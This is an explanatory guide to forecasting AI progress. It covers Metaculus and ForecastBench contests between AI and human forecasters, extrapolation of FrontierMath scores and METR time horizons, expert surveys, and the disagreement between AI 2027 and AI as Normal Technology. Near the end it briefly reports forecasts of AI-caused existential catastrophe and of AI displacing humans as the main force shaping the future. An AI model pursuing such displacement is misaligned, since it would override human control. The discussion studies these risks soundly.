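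Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters deserve a separate test without the correction, because other people had singled them out three weeks earlier. Tested this way, Cassi has *p* = 0.004 and the superforecasters have *p* = 0.017. The argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled out Cassi's system for being at the top of the leaderboard. The later test used largely the same questions, so any luck that put the system at the top would also have helped it pass. A fairer test would use only questions settled after July.

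### Live contests on Metaculus

Metaculus runs contests that avoid several of these problems, because bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions at about the same time. In the spring 2026 contest, described in *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professionals whom Metaculus chose for their track records answered 99 questions that also went to the bots. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it together. The bots had the last 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

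Metaculus combined the ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. It chose the bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the 99 questions used to compare the teams.

For a yes-or-no question where the answer is yes, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* is the bot team's probability and *p* is the professionals'. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for example about 41% where the professionals gave 50%.

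Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for all six contests.

| Contest | Bots' average score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove equality. In the contest at the end of 2024, the professionals' lead of 8.9 points was not significant, because the 95% interval, −18.8 to 1, included zero. A claim of parity then would have looked mistaken six months later, after the professionals had won the next two contests by much larger margins.

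The spring 2026 result is stronger evidence that the two sides are close, because its interval was much narrower, from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals' true lead is therefore unlikely to have been more than about 5 points, which means giving the actual outcome about 5% more probability. The improvement since mid-2025 is also too large to be chance, because that contest's interval, from −28.63 to −11.41, doesn't overlap with the spring 2026 one. The change from spring to summer 2026 was not significant, so it doesn't show that the bots are still catching up.

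These contests address some of Good Judgment's objections, because the human forecasts were new and the professionals could work together. In July, Good Judgment praised the contests for keeping their human baseline up to date and noted that the professionals had won all of them "by a large margin". The spring results, which Metaculus published in September, no longer showed a large margin.

The near-tie applies only to the best bots. When Wilson combined all 274 bots in the summer contest, they scored −12.08. Individual professionals also did better than individual bots, taking the top four places and six of the top ten. In the spring, they would have taken nine of the top ten.

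The bots improved partly because the software around the models got better. Metaculus also enters simple bots that use one standard prompt. The best of these finished 2nd out of 96 in mid-2025 but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, as more elaborate bots from other entrants overtook them. An analyst who followed only the simple bots would have underestimated what AI could do.

### How close AI is to the best forecasters

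By November 2026, Alexander (2026) considered the matter settled, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans on traditional questions. "Equal" is a reasonable reading of the Metaculus results for the best systems, at least on questions that resolve within a few months. "Beat" has less support. Some of it comes from the public Metaculus Cup, where bots held five of the top ten places in August, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. The contest was still going on, and de Neufville works with a company that makes one of the bots. The post did, however, reverse de Neufville's position of a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best forecasters.

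It is well established that the best AI systems have improved greatly since mid-2025 and are now close to professional forecasters on short-term questions, but not that they are more accurate. There is no good evidence either way on questions that take years to settle, subjects with little data, or conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander lists conditional questions among the main things still to test.

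The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December, and Alexander's article still relied on the July post. New forecasts would replace the 2024 baseline and reduce the uncertainty from having only 57 human answers. They would not satisfy Good Judgment if the superforecasters again work alone and forecast only once. Good Judgment has proposed a contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts over time on questions chosen by decision-makers.

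## Turning measured progress into a range of dates

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and reading off when it reaches a target. The right curve depends on the measure. A straight line can work over short distances, log odds work better for percentage scores, and doubling times suit quantities without a ceiling, such as the length of a task.

### A straight line to the superforecasters

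On ForecastBench, where lower scores are better, OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023) had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.131, GPT-4.5 (February 2025) had 0.101, and the superforecasters had 0.081. The models improved by 0.030 in 23 months. At that rate, the remaining gap of 0.020 would take about 15 more months to close, so the models would match the superforecasters around the middle of 2026.

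In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute fitted a line to the record-setting models instead of using only two. The slope was almost the same, 0.016 points a year, but the new line reached the superforecasters' score in November 2026, about five months later. The two-model line gave an earlier date because it ran through GPT-4.5's score, which was better than the trend. Working back from November 2026 at 0.016 a year gives a score of about 0.109 for February 2025, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101.

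The institute's 95% interval for parity ran from December 2025 to January 2028. A later fit put parity in October 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to September 2027.

It also fitted the two halves of the benchmark separately and got June 2026 for dataset questions and March 2026 for market questions. Both dates are earlier than the one for the whole benchmark, probably because different models led on each half, while a model had to do well on both to lead overall. The market date is less reliable because GPT-4.5 had submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions.

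The institute compared its dates with two guesses from a podcast. The election forecaster Nate Silver expected parity in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in 1 to 2. Cowen's guess assumed only that the measured trend would continue. For parity to take even ten years, the low end of Silver's range, progress would have had to slow to about 0.002 points a year, an eighth of the measured rate. That was possible, since the last part of the gap might be the hardest to close and superforecasters might improve by using AI themselves, but Silver's guess was justified only if there was reason to expect a slowdown that large.

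AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, a month before the projected date. In July, the institute reported that they had probably reached parity overall, although its data could not rule out a meaningful gap. The comparison with the line is imperfect because the leading systems in 2026 could search for news and combine several models, while the line was based on models given only simple prompts. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus estimated that such additions improve performance about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. The same post extended a trend in Metaculus's own scores and projected a score of about 31 for the best AI systems in July 2026, against 36 for the top professionals. Both straight lines therefore still put AI behind the best humans in July, when ForecastBench's results already suggested parity.

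A straight line also can't continue for long. If the institute's line carried on past parity, AI would forecast every event perfectly by the end of 2031.

### Log odds and FrontierMath

Straight-line extrapolation fails even sooner for percentage scores, which cannot exceed 100%. The best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024, before OpenAI announced its o3 model, to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Adding the same 38.7 points each year gives 79% at the end of 2026 and 118% a year later.

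Log odds avoid this problem. The log odds of a score *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are zero at 50% and have no upper or lower limit. If log odds rise steadily, the percentage score follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in between. Going from 2% to 4% is therefore about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, though people naturally compare it with going from 10% to 12%. In August 2025, Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, and AI passed that before the end of 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says the forecast was much too low partly because it neglected the S-shaped curve.

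To project FrontierMath, an analyst can take the change in log odds over 2025 and add it again for 2026:

- **Starting from 2%:** log odds rose from −3.89 to −0.38, a change of 3.52. Another 3.52 gives 3.14, which is a score of 96%.
- **Starting from 24%, OpenAI's figure for o3:** log odds rose from −1.15 to −0.38, a change of 0.78. Another 0.78 gives 0.40, which is a score of 60%.

By September 2026, the best score was 94%, according to Todd. The first projection now looks excellent and the second poor, but their starting scores were only weeks apart. Starting from 2% includes o3's leap in a normal year's progress and so predicts another leap in 2026, while starting from 24% excludes it and predicts a year like the rest of 2025. Nobody could have known from the scores alone which projection would be more accurate.

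The figures also came from different testers, with OpenAI reporting the 24% and Epoch AI the 40.7%. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%, and starting from that instead of 24% gives a projection of 67% for the end of 2026.

A bigger problem is that the 2025 and 2026 scores come from different versions of the benchmark. The standard version in 2025 had 290 unpublished problems and dated from that February, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), so even the December 2024 scores came from an earlier version. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June it released a corrected benchmark, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, after fixing 135 problems and removing another 12, together 42% of the old set. Backlist's *FrontierMath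 v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

The 94% score from September almost certainly refers to the corrected problems. A score that high was probably impossible on the old ones, because a model that solves a faulty problem correctly usually gets no credit. If a third of the problems were faulty, the highest achievable score was about 67%. The projection of 96% was therefore close to the result only because Epoch AI changed the test.

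For a fairer comparison, the analyst can divide the old scores by two thirds to estimate what they would have been on valid problems, and then repeat the calculation. This assumes that models got no credit for any faulty problem.

| Starting score, end of 2024 | Projection for the end of 2026, old scores | Projection with adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (best before o3) | 96% | 99% |
| 18.7% (o3, tested by Epoch AI) | 67% | 86% |
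| 24% (o3, tested by OpenAI) | 60% | 81% |

With this adjustment, the projection from 24% misses by 13 points instead of 34, so more than half of the apparent error may come from the change of problems. The rest seems to be a real acceleration, and there was evidence of it before the correction. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old problems. METR had published results for GPT-5.4 by 10 April, but the slower projection would not have reached 50% until late June.

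Forecasters could not easily have known about the ceiling. When Epoch AI published an earlier analysis, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate.

### Doubling times

For a quantity that grows by doubling, the calculation is:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current level)

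In May 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was about 3 hours. Reaching 40 hours, a working week, takes log₂(40 ÷ 3) = 3.74 doublings. That is about 15 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months and 26 months if it doubles every 7, so it would reach 40 hours in August 2027 or July 2028.

METR's data support both doubling times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon, depending on how far back the data go. METR finds that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend.

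| Models included | Doubling time | From 3 to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 24 months |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 16 months |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 11 months |

The projected date also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's previous set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would make the date two and a half months later.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

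METR's 228 tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model tries each one several times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the fitted curve, which is equivalent to:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, a model with a 4-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

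The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human completion times are the weakest part of the data for long tasks. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. But of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, it had measured times for only 5 and estimated the rest.

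In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. An analyst who assumes the horizon doubles every 4 months would expect it to reach 40 hours 5 months later if the true value was 16 hours, and 9 months later if it was 8.5. If the true value was 55 hours, the model had already passed 40 hours.

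METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America.

### Critics of the time horizon

Some critics object that the error bars are too wide. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 overlap substantially, although the latter came out 15 months later and was clearly better. Claude Opus 4.6 might even have been a year ahead of the trend without METR's data showing it. METR largely agrees, and considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. For example, leaving out the tasks it had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7.

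Others argue that the estimates are biased downward. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* stresses that the human times come only from people who succeeded, which makes people look better than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting failed human attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR describes an upward bias. Errors in the human times probably make some of its longest tasks look longer than they are, and correcting this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%.

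The shape of the curve can also distort the result. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people only a few minutes, which flattened its curve and extended it towards longer tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled.

These large changes to the horizons move a forecast date only slightly. Lowering a horizon by 30% removes about half a doubling, which delays the date by about two months if the horizon doubles every 4 months. An error in the doubling time matters more in longer projections, because it affects every doubling. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would move a 15-month projection by at most a month and a half. The doubling time could still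 be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

Fithian found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 is easy. Models can cross that range quickly with little real improvement, which can make the measured doubling time too short. GPT-4 started near the bottom of the range, at under 4 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had reached an hour by early 2025, so part of the acceleration around 2024 could be an artefact. But progress stayed fast after models left the range. METR's estimates rose from 2 hours for o3 in April 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every four months.

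Naam objects that the horizons don't describe real work. They differed from the companies' internal figures by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, and OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations predicted. METR had already warned that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and that a horizon describes what a newcomer to a project, rather than an experienced employee, could do in that time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of tasks, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

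A forecaster who cares about real work can convert Naam's 33-fold gap into a delay. The gap is about five doublings, so real work trails the benchmark by about 20 months if the doubling time is 4 months, or 35 months if it is 7. This assumes both grow at the same rate. If Naam is right about OpenAI's figures, the delay will be longer.

### What a fitted interval leaves out

A fitted interval usually reflects how far past results were scattered around the curve. It assumes the curve will continue, so it leaves out some of the main ways forecasts go wrong.

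The trend behind a forecast can change. In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons were doubling every seven months but saw signs of a faster pace in 2024. In August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Nobody could be sure at the time whether the faster pace would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, and turned out too low because the new one continued. The trend may have changed again since. METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled since October 2025. If that carried over to time horizons, a four-month doubling time would become two months.

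**Limits on inputs.** *METR Time Horizons* attributes the fast pace to rapidly rising spending on reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Once this training uses a large share of all computing, spending on it can grow only as fast as the total. The article therefore expected a slower pace from 2026 or 2027. The acceleration at Anthropic is so far evidence against this slowdown, but it could still happen. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up without an obvious shortage of computing power refutes the strongest claims about bottlenecks but doesn't rule out a later shortage.

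**Saturation.** A benchmark near its ceiling can hide progress and also make the estimates it still gives very uncertain. METR's data included 19 software tasks that it expected to take people more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The five it never solved were too few to measure how much better the next model was.

Always adding a delay between a benchmark score and the real capability would have been right for work inside AI companies, which seems to lag behind the benchmarks, but wrong for mathematics. Todd had expected a large gap between solving FrontierMath's problems, which have known answers, and doing original research, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

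### Mixing several trends

Forecasters can include these possibilities by giving each trend a weight, working out the chance under each trend that the target is reached by a given date, and taking the weighted average of those chances. Averaging the doubling times first would be a mistake, because if the horizon will double either every 4 months or every 14, a forecast based on 9 months is likely to be wrong in both cases.

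The trend's history can help set the weights. Time horizons have had one fairly clear change of pace in about seven years, or two if the recent acceleration is general. That is a rate of 14% to 29% a year, so the chance of at least one change over two years is between 27% and 49%. Because these rates are based on very few cases, a cautious forecaster might use the top of that range and give the current pace a weight of about 50%.

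The table applies this to the 80% horizon, from 3 hours at the beginning of May 2026 to a target of 40 hours. The 2-month row assumes that the acceleration at Anthropic extends to time horizons, the 7-month row that progress returns to the long-run trend, and the 14-month row that progress runs into serious limits. The weights are illustrative. Each row also allows for error in its trend by assigning an 80% chance that the real wait is within a factor of 1.4 of the calculated one.

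| Doubling time | Weight | Calculated wait | By end of 2026 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 15% | 7 months | 61% | >99% | >99% | >99% |
| 4 months | 50% | 15 months | 1% | 88% | >99% | >99% |
| 7 months | 20% | 26 months | <1% | 14% | 79% | >99% |
| 14 months | 15% | 52 months | <1% | <1% | 2% | 61% |
| **Weighted average** | | | **9%** | **62%** | **81%** | **94%** |

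The 4-month trend alone gives an 80% range from March 2027 to January 2028. The mixture gives January 2027 to April 2030. Its median is September 2027, less than two months later than the 4-month trend's median, but its range is four times as wide. Most of the extra width is on the late side, because slower progress would delay the date by years, whereas faster progress could bring it forward by only months.

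Publishing the weights lets other people change them. Someone who moves 10 percentage points of weight from the 4-month trend to the 7-month one lowers the chance for the end of 2027 by 7 points, to about 54%. Two forecasters can then see whether they disagree about the pace of progress or about something else, such as whether the benchmark matters.

The mixture still covers only the benchmark result. A forecast about real software work would need another step, such as adding a weighted set of possible delays. The mixture can use just a few trends, since adding a fifth or sixth rarely changes the answer as much as a modest change to the weights.

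### When to use a base rate

A trend is useful only if there are several comparable measurements and the target is on the same scale. Many important questions don't meet these conditions. For example, before AI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, there was no trend in progress on the problem to extend. FrontierMath scores were rising quickly, but no score corresponds to disproving a particular conjecture.

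For events like this, the forecaster can start from a base rate, such as the share of similar problems that people have solved per decade. The worked example on the Millennium Prize Problems uses this method. If a fraction *r* of comparable cases happen each year, the chance of at least one success in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. A rate of 2% a year gives about 10% over five years. But a rate based on decades of human work may be far too low once AI can attempt every problem on a list. Trends in related benchmarks are then a reason to raise the base rate, though they aren't enough to set a date.

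Base rates also work for the human decisions that a question depends on. A forecast that a model will pass a threshold on METR's chart by a deadline also depends on whether METR publishes the measurement by then. According to the update list on its page, METR added at least one model in 11 of the 15 months from March 2025 to May 2026, a monthly base rate of 73%. That rate was probably too high for the months that followed, because the newest models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

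## Finding out what experts disagree about

Experts who have seen the same trends give dates for advanced AI that are decades apart. An analyst can use their forecasts more easily after checking who made them, which question each expert answered, and where their reasoning differs.

### Reading a survey

Of the two main surveys of AI experts, LEAP picks people for their standing in the field, while AI Impacts writes to every researcher it can reach who published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year.

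*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey. Participants also explain their forecasts, and they wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves.

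LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) received answers from 277 experts, about 82% of the panel. That is a high rate, but the panel members had already agreed to take part, so it doesn't show what experts who turned LEAP down would have said.

AI Impacts' latest published results are from October 2023. It wrote to 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. Its *FAQ* compares this with a 4% response rate for a similar survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts paid people to take part, and its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be the main ones to reply. It ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon", and they don't seem to have appeared since.

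A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Researchers who studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to answer as the average researcher, and they expected human-level AI sooner. A representative survey would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

Open surveys can attract a much less typical group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of the people who answered the AI Digest survey expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030. This is AI Impacts' term for machines that beat people at every task. The median answer in AI Impacts' own survey was 2047.

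In spring 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, and its superforecasters gave 2047. The experts' date is later than AI Impacts' date, even though they answered two and a half years afterwards and LEAP's definition leaves out physical work. Part of the difference comes from the wording, since LEAP asked about a commercial product that beats a 90th-percentile professional, while AI Impacts asked only what would be feasible. The rest probably comes from who answered.

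Definitions can vary even within one document. In its post on these results, the Forecasting Research Institute sets the threshold at the 90th-percentile professional in the main text but at "the top human performance" in a footnote. Anyone who quotes the 2050 date needs to know which definition the panel saw.

The form of a question also affects the answers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, half the researchers named the years by which they would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave the chance for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the 50% date was 2040 for the first group, 17 years away, and 2057 for the second, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

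Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that merging experts' forecasts takes judgment. The analyst fits a curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves, which AI Impacts does by averaging them. If three researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 95%, 90% and 10%, the average is 65% but the median is 90%, so with averaging, a minority with very late dates can delay the combined date considerably.

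### How wide the answers are

LEAP's 25% and 75% dates for AGI are 2039 and 2065. This 26-year range reflects how unsure a typical expert is, but not how much experts disagree with each other. Murphy and colleagues found that these two kinds of variation were about equally large across the questions in the first three waves. If that also holds for AGI, a range that includes both should be about √2 times as wide, or 37 years.

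Experts disagree widely on some questions. LEAP asked what share of US sales of newly approved drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The median forecast was 25%, but a quarter of the experts said 10% or less and another quarter said 50% or more.

An expert's profession is a weak predictor of their answers. The institute compared the professions in pairs on each question and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. These data give almost no support to the common belief that economists doubt AI while people in the industry expect fast progress.

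The band around the combined curve in AI Impacts' charts was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues say this only reflects the larger sample, which allows a better estimate of the average view, and warn against reading it as growing agreement.

### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. But LEAP had actually asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each of three scenarios at the end of 2030. Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out why it matters.

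Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress had been rapid and 20% if it hadn't. On these estimates, the chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

A third quantity is the expected share of votes. If the expert expects 85% of panelists to vote for "rapid" in the first case and 20% in the second, the expected share is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%. That is the best answer under LEAP's scoring rule, which squares the errors. If the rule used the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%. So an expert with one consistent set of beliefs could answer 20%, 23%, 35% or 36%, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

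Few people will do this calculation in the middle of a survey. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, and people who expected less than that had no scenario to choose.

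The institute corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the predicted share of panelists. It defended the question by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas it can count votes and score the forecasts. It also said that it trusts the panel as a whole more than any one member, so a forecast of the panel's opinion is worth having. It added that the error didn't affect the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that the criticism concerned one question out of 18.

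The defence justifies asking about votes, but not asking only about votes. LEAP could have met both aims by following titotal's suggestion to ask for the probability directly and add a question that can be scored. Nobody can recover the experts' beliefs from the existing answers, because nobody knows how many experts answered the question as written.

### Five reasons for a gap

Once the numbers are clear, the analyst can look for the reasons behind them. Most disagreements about AI timelines come from one or more of five sources, and the analyst can ask a question to help identify each one.

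| Source of the gap | What to ask both sides |
|---|---|
| Definitions | What is your date for this exact written question? |
| Facts | What can the best system do today, and how do you know? |
| Models of progress | What will speed progress up or slow it down from here? |
| Base rates | Leaving AI aside, how often does a change this large happen this fast? |
| Transfer from tests to work | If AI got the top score tomorrow, how long until it could do the job? |

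Differences over definitions and facts are a sensible place to start, because people can often settle them in an afternoon, but they rarely explain the whole disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

For the other three, the analyst can ask each side to forecast again using one of the other side's assumptions. Suppose one forecaster's median is 2031 and another's is 2051. The first expects AI to do the job a year after it passes the test, and the second expects this to take much longer. If the second forecaster accepts the one-year delay for the sake of argument and moves to 2041, disagreement about transfer accounts for about half of the gap. Repeating the exercise in the other direction is useful because assumptions interact, so the two answers can differ.

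People sometimes misidentify the source of their disagreement. Two forecasters may argue for an hour about a question of fact, such as whether a benchmark result was fair, even though neither would change their forecast by more than a month if the other were right.

### Lifland and Erdil

Experts can make nearly identical forecasts for next year's benchmarks and still differ enormously on when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was about 2031 at the time, and Ege Erdil, who expected it to take several decades. If both expect similar progress on benchmarks, scores that match those expectations give neither a reason to change his AGI forecast.

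Their published arguments suggest two main sources for the gap. One is transfer, or how soon success on test tasks will carry over to real work. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI programmer by estimating when AI would reach the ceiling on a set of machine-learning research tasks, then adding time for the ways real projects differ, such as larger codebases and slower feedback. Erdil, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), expects the remaining differences to take far longer to overcome, because skills that people find easy, such as staying on course through a long project, may be among the hardest for AI.

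They also disagree about how AI will progress. Lifland expects AI to speed up AI research, which would produce better AI and speed up research again. Erdil doubts that this loop can run on software alone, since researchers also need computing power for experiments, and automated researchers would need even more.

A good question for Lifland and Erdil would therefore avoid benchmarks. It could be whether AI research at a leading lab will become three times as fast while the lab's computing power grows at its usual rate. That is much more likely if Lifland's argument is right than if Erdil's is.

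### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

The best-known public disagreement of this kind is between two works from April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then research at a leading company, and far surpasses people by the end of 2027. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI to electricity. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, because people have to turn new methods into products, learn to trust them and reorganise their work.

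Members of both groups later wrote a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate soon, that AI might still fail at mundane tasks, and that nobody knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

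Both sides expected benchmarks to saturate, so a saturated benchmark, such as ARC-AGI-3 in late 2026, isn't evidence for either. They disagree partly about whether AI research can speed itself up and partly about the base rate. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the history of earlier technologies, while *AI 2027* treats automated research as having no close precedent.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace greatly surprised the first group. In Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026 had been less than 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all six forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI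 ones. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The update also shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of model, even when the facts are the same. Adjusting the group's existing model to match METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027, while extending the trend in staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, so the general shift is more reliable than any of the dates.

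The same news matters less to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is mainly about how long a better method takes to have effects. Evidence on this delay is mixed. Coding agents spread through software projects within about a year, much faster than electric motors spread through factories, but firms that used AI gained less in software output than in coding.

Narayanan and Kapoor made one prediction that people can test soon. They expected AI not to meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. The near-ties in the 2026 Metaculus contests are consistent with this prediction, but a clear win for the bots would count against it.

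### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion can close such a gap. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 22 participants in two equal groups. They discussed the risk from AI rather than the date of a capability, but the method works for either.

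The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. In an earlier tournament, all of them had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1% and had given good reasons. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The institute expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

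The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online and held calls in pairs every two weeks. On these calls, each person had to summarise the other's view before the pair looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change at least one side's forecast.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
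|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small movement came only partly from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Four sceptics lowered their forecasts and five raised theirs, not counting one who corrected a typo.

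Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned participants, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive doesn't explain much of it either. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

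The groups differed on what would follow. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

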